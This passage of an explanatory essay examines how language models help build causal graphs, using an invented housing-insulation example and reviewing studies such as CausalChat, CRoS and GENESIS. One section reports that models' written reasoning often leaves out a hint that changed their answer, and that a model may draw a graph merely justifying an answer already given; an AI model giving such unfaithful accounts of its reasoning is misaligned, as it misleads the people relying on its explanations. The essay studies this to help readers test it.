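3. **Sources.** The model cites a study for each arrow. All seven studies exist and report the link.
4. **Conclusion.** Every back-door path from insulation to asthma attacks runs through income, so DAGitty recommends holding income fixed. The model was wrong to include damp, a mediator, because holding it fixed would hide the whole benefit.
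5. **Data.** Six variables form 15 pairs, and eight of them have no arrow. The graph implies an independence for each of the eight. For example, insulation and parental smoking should be unrelated among families with the same income. A large survey supports all eight.

The survey can't confirm the direction of every arrow. Eight graphs imply these same independencies. In four of them damp causes insulation, as it would if families insulated their homes because of damp, and only the dates rule those four out.

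The charity corrects the advice and holds only income fixed. But the graph lacks a variable, the age of the house. Suppose that older houses are harder to insulate and also more prone to damp. These invented figures are for families with the same income, half of whom live in old houses:

| Houses | Share insulated | Damp if insulated | Damp if not insulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 50% | 60% |
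| New | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 50% | 18% | 52% |

Insulation lowers the risk of damp by 10 percentage points in old and new houses alike. If the analysis leaves out the age of the house, insulation seems to lower the risk by 34 points, because most of the insulated houses are new and new houses are less damp. If 30% of children in damp homes and 10% of those in dry homes have an asthma attack, insulation really lowers the risk of an attack by 2 points (10% of 20). The charity's analysis would give 6.8 points.

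The model's original advice would have given an estimated benefit of zero, which is closer to the truth than 6.8. Correcting one error therefore made the estimate worse, but the correction was right, and the charity would need it after adding the age of the house.

None of the five checks could have found that the age of the house was missing. A variable that isn't in the graph can't form a loop, have the wrong date or lack a source. The data didn't reveal it either. Age affects insulation and damp, which already have an arrow between them, and income already has an arrow to both, so all eight independencies still hold. The cited study on insulation and damp may also have overlooked age, which alone would make insulated houses less damp on average.

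A surveyor would probably think of the age of the house at once. A layperson might too, but couldn't tell whether anything else was missing from the diagram.

### Long paths and missing arrows

A graph can consist mostly of correct arrows and still be unreliable over a long path. If each arrow has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a path of five arrows has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being entirely correct. Errors may instead cluster, for example because the model used the wrong meaning for one variable. Whether or not errors are independent, the chance that the whole path is correct is between 50% and 90%.

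GPT-4 did worse than this on the Alzheimer's graph, where nine of its 13 arrows were correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, a five-arrow path would be entirely correct only 16% of the time. A wrong arrow doesn't always make the conclusion wrong, though. If the false arrow skips a mediator, the first variable on the path still causes the last.

Missing arrows are easy to overlook. The reference graph for Alzheimer's has 11 variables, which form 55 pairs, and 19 arrows. Leaving the other 36 pairs unconnected amounts to claiming that they have no direct link. Ellison and Rhoma note that each of these claims is very specific. A missing arrow sets the direct effect to exactly zero, whereas an arrow leaves its size and sign open.

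GPT-4's version left 42 pairs of variables without an arrow. It missed ten of the 19 true arrows, though it may have drawn up to four of those backwards, in which case they were counted among its false arrows. So between six and ten of the 42 pairs should have had an arrow, or roughly one in seven to one in four.

Rodrigues and colleagues recommend starting with an arrow between every pair of variables and removing one only for a stated reason, so that readers can distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight. A non-expert could similarly ask a model to give a reason for every pair it left unconnected, which would mean eight reasons for the insulation graph. The reader might not be able to judge them all, but could take the vague ones to an expert. Because this checks only pairs of variables already in the graph, it can't reveal a missing variable.

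### How well do people check causal graphs?

Even reading a large graph accurately is difficult. Ellison and Rhoma describe a review of 144 published graphs in which the reviewers recorded the wrong number of variables or arrows for 39% of them. Mistakes were more common with larger graphs and less common when the arrows all ran down or across the page. A reader can reasonably ask a model for that layout, or for a plain list of arrows. Ellison and Rhoma also warn that readers may assume work is rigorous just because it includes a causal graph.

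Experts overlook variables too. Rodrigues and colleagues held an online workshop on the effects of written online consultations in English primary care. The 20 participants included patients, doctors, other health workers, researchers and health service managers. They worked in three groups, and the organisers separately drew graphs from published research. For the question of how online consultations affect the use of hospital services, the combined graph had 15 confounders:

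- both sides named seven, such as the patient's age and income;
- only the organisers named six, such as the doctor's clinical experience;
- only the workshop group named two, the patient's level of English and digital literacy.

The group had only two half-hour sessions, which may explain some of its omissions. Nobody knows whether the list of 15 is complete. The organisers searched five academic databases and still missed two confounders that people with experience of the service thought of. A language model that relies on published text could miss such variables too.

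The organisers had expected workshop participants to draw their own arrows, but this was too hard for people new to the method, so a facilitator drew the graph while the participants talked.

In *CausalChat*, Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could help non-experts with this task. The CausalChat program prompts GPT-4 with several questions about a pair of variables, such as whether more of A causes less of B, and charts the answers. Six university students with no background in epidemiology took a short course on causal graphs and had to pass a quiz. They then received a graph of five public health variables joined by nine lines without directions. For each line, they could choose a direction, delete it, or add a confounder or mediator.

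Each student decided on three lines using a statistical score of how well a change fitted the data. They decided on three more using both the score and GPT-4's written answers, and on the last three using CausalChat's charts.

| Help available | Wrong decisions, out of 18 | Valid confounders added | Valid mediators added | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical score | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
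| GPT-4's written answers | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3.3 |
| CausalChat's charts | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4.2 |

The charts seem to have helped a lot. The average time per line fell from 3.3 minutes with the written answers to 0.9 with the charts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last three lines were also the hardest, because students chose the easy ones first. But all six students used the three kinds of help in the same order, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

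With GPT-4's written answers, the students became more confident while making slightly more mistakes. Over-reliance on the model would produce this pattern, but a difference of two mistakes among 18 decisions is too small to show that it happened. The students may also have reached lines that were harder to judge.

Three public health experts also tried CausalChat on a graph with two undirected lines and one reversed arrow, and all three arrived at a valid graph. One of them expected withdrawal treatment to appear as a mediator between opioid prescriptions and opioid deaths, and CausalChat suggested it. A layperson wouldn't have noticed if CausalChat had left it out. The same expert proposed adding a warning that some arrows might be reversed or missing.

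Neither the students nor the experts had to judge a finished graph drawn by a model. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to plant known errors, including missing variables, in such graphs and count how many of the errors people accepted.

### Does the graph show why the model gave its answer?

If the charity first asks whether to insulate homes and then asks for a causal graph, the model may draw one that fits the answer it has already given. The graph would then justify that answer without showing how the model reached it.

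Studies of written reasoning suggest that a model's explanation may leave out something that influenced its answer. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, an accurate account of the reasoning would mention the hint. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with a method that favours correct answers that depend on the order of the reasoning steps. If shuffling the steps makes the answer much less probable, the reasoning probably contributed to it.

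After this training, the model acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative method. It still left out something that had changed its answer about two-thirds of the time. These figures come from one small model's written reasoning, so they can't show how often causal graphs mislead in the same way.

There is some evidence from graphs themselves, because GPT-4o's answers about stories told backwards didn't always follow from the causal chains it had extracted.

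A non-expert can test whether the model's answer depends on the graph. In the insulation example, the charity could delete the arrow from insulation to damp, tell the model to treat the altered graph as correct, and repeat the question. No chain of arrows would then lead from insulation to asthma attacks, so the model should answer that insulation has no effect on them. If it still recommends insulation, its answer doesn't depend on the graph.

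A graph that fails this test may still be correct about asthma, and the charity could use DAGitty to draw conclusions from it. But the graph wouldn't explain why the model recommended insulation.

### Should a model decide which arrows to draw?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that language models should not decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They would let a model suggest where a statistical procedure should search, but the data would determine the graph.

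Their theoretical argument compares two formulas. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The second formula is the product that a causal graph implies, in which each variable depends only on its direct causes.

If rain wets the ground and wet ground makes people walk carefully, then once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained tells us nothing more about how people walk. Wu and colleagues argue that a language model can't represent this, because it still takes the word "rain" into account. But their formula for language models is true of any sequence, and a model can receive the word "rain" and learn that it makes no difference to the prediction. That formula also describes words, while their causal formula describes events, so the contrast between them doesn't show that a model can't learn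 about causes.

Wu and colleagues make a better case with their experiments. They combined GPT-4's suggested arrows with data on 14 published graphs, using a score that could in principle override the suggestions. When the prompts contained ordinary background text from sources such as Wikipedia, most of the wrong suggestions remained. Carefully edited prompts led to fewer errors, but they often stated the causal links outright. The researchers conclude that some published successes reflect what was put into the prompt.

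The ban is difficult to apply consistently. In Wu and colleagues' search method, the model removes pairs of variables it considers very unlikely to be causally linked, and suggests which arrow to drop when a loop appears. The search can't give a statistical score to an arrow it never considers, so the model still has some influence over which arrows exist.

The models' typical errors support only half of the ban. Models tend to draw too many arrows, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone whether an arrow exists. But a ban on using their knowledge of direction would exclude what they do best. Kitson and Constantinou found language models better than statistical algorithms at directing true connections, and in the charity's case, common statistical scores couldn't determine the direction between insulation and damp.

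Thorat, Kolla and colleagues (2026), in *GENESIS*, take the opposite approach. They let language models settle uncertain arrows, provided that every arrow in the final graph comes with a recorded justification. GENESIS works in five steps:

1. GPT-5 proposes up to 40 patterns of three variables (chains, common causes and common effects) and gives its confidence in each.
2. Statistical tests score the patterns and their arrows against data.
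3. A program combines these scores, drops the weakest arrows and marks others as uncertain.
4. It keeps an uncertain arrow if each variable is in the other's Markov blanket, according to both the data and a second language model. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.
5. For any arrow still in doubt, GPT-5 writes five competing explanations, and a third model, Gemini 3 Pro, acts as a judge and decides whether to keep the arrow.

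Thorat and colleagues report that 100% of the arrows are traceable, which the design guarantees because every arrow must pass one of these steps to enter the graph. Traceable arrows can still be wrong. In the published lists for 1,000 observations, six of the 26 arrows on the Child graph and two of the nine on the Asia graph were false. The two false arrows on Asia ran from tuberculosis and lung cancer to shortness of breath, skipping the variable in between.

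A Markov blanket doesn't prove that an arrow belongs between two variables, because two causes of the same effect are in each other's Markov blankets even if no arrow connects them. In the published Child graph, the condition of the lung tissue and the blood flow through the lungs both affect the chest X-ray, but no arrow connects them. GENESIS drew a false arrow between them and recorded the Markov blanket as its justification. If one variable is in another's Markov blanket, the reverse is also true, so the blanket can't show which way an arrow points.

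The language model's own decisions were more accurate. All five arrows that the judge kept across the two graphs were correct, whereas five of the 11 arrows on Child that rested on statistical scores were false. This is evidence against a complete ban, but five arrows are very few, and both graphs are famous. The prompt for Asia also told GPT-5 that tuberculosis and lung cancer combine in the variable "either", which reveals two of the eight arrows. Wu and colleagues say this kind of help inflates results.

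A written record lets outsiders check the work. In the paper's main example, the arrow from smoking to cancer has a combined score of 0.62, but the published weights give about 0.55. The difference doesn't affect the decision, because both values fall in the uncertain range. The list for Asia has a more serious problem. It has three errors, two false arrows and one missing arrow, but the paper reports an average structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 0.33 over six runs on the same graph with the same amount of data. That average amounts to only two errors across all six runs.

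There is no such record for missing arrows, because the published lists cover only the arrows GENESIS kept. It missed five of the 25 true arrows in the Child network and one of the eight in Asia. If GPT-5 doesn't include an arrow in any of its patterns in the first step, no later step considers it. A fuller record would give a reason for every unconnected pair, as in the procedure that Rodrigues and colleagues recommend.

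Both methods also take the list of variables as given. If the housing charity used either of them on its six variables, the method would not add the age of the houses to the list. The strong correlation in the data would still support a link between insulation and damp, and GENESIS would also write a justification for the arrow.
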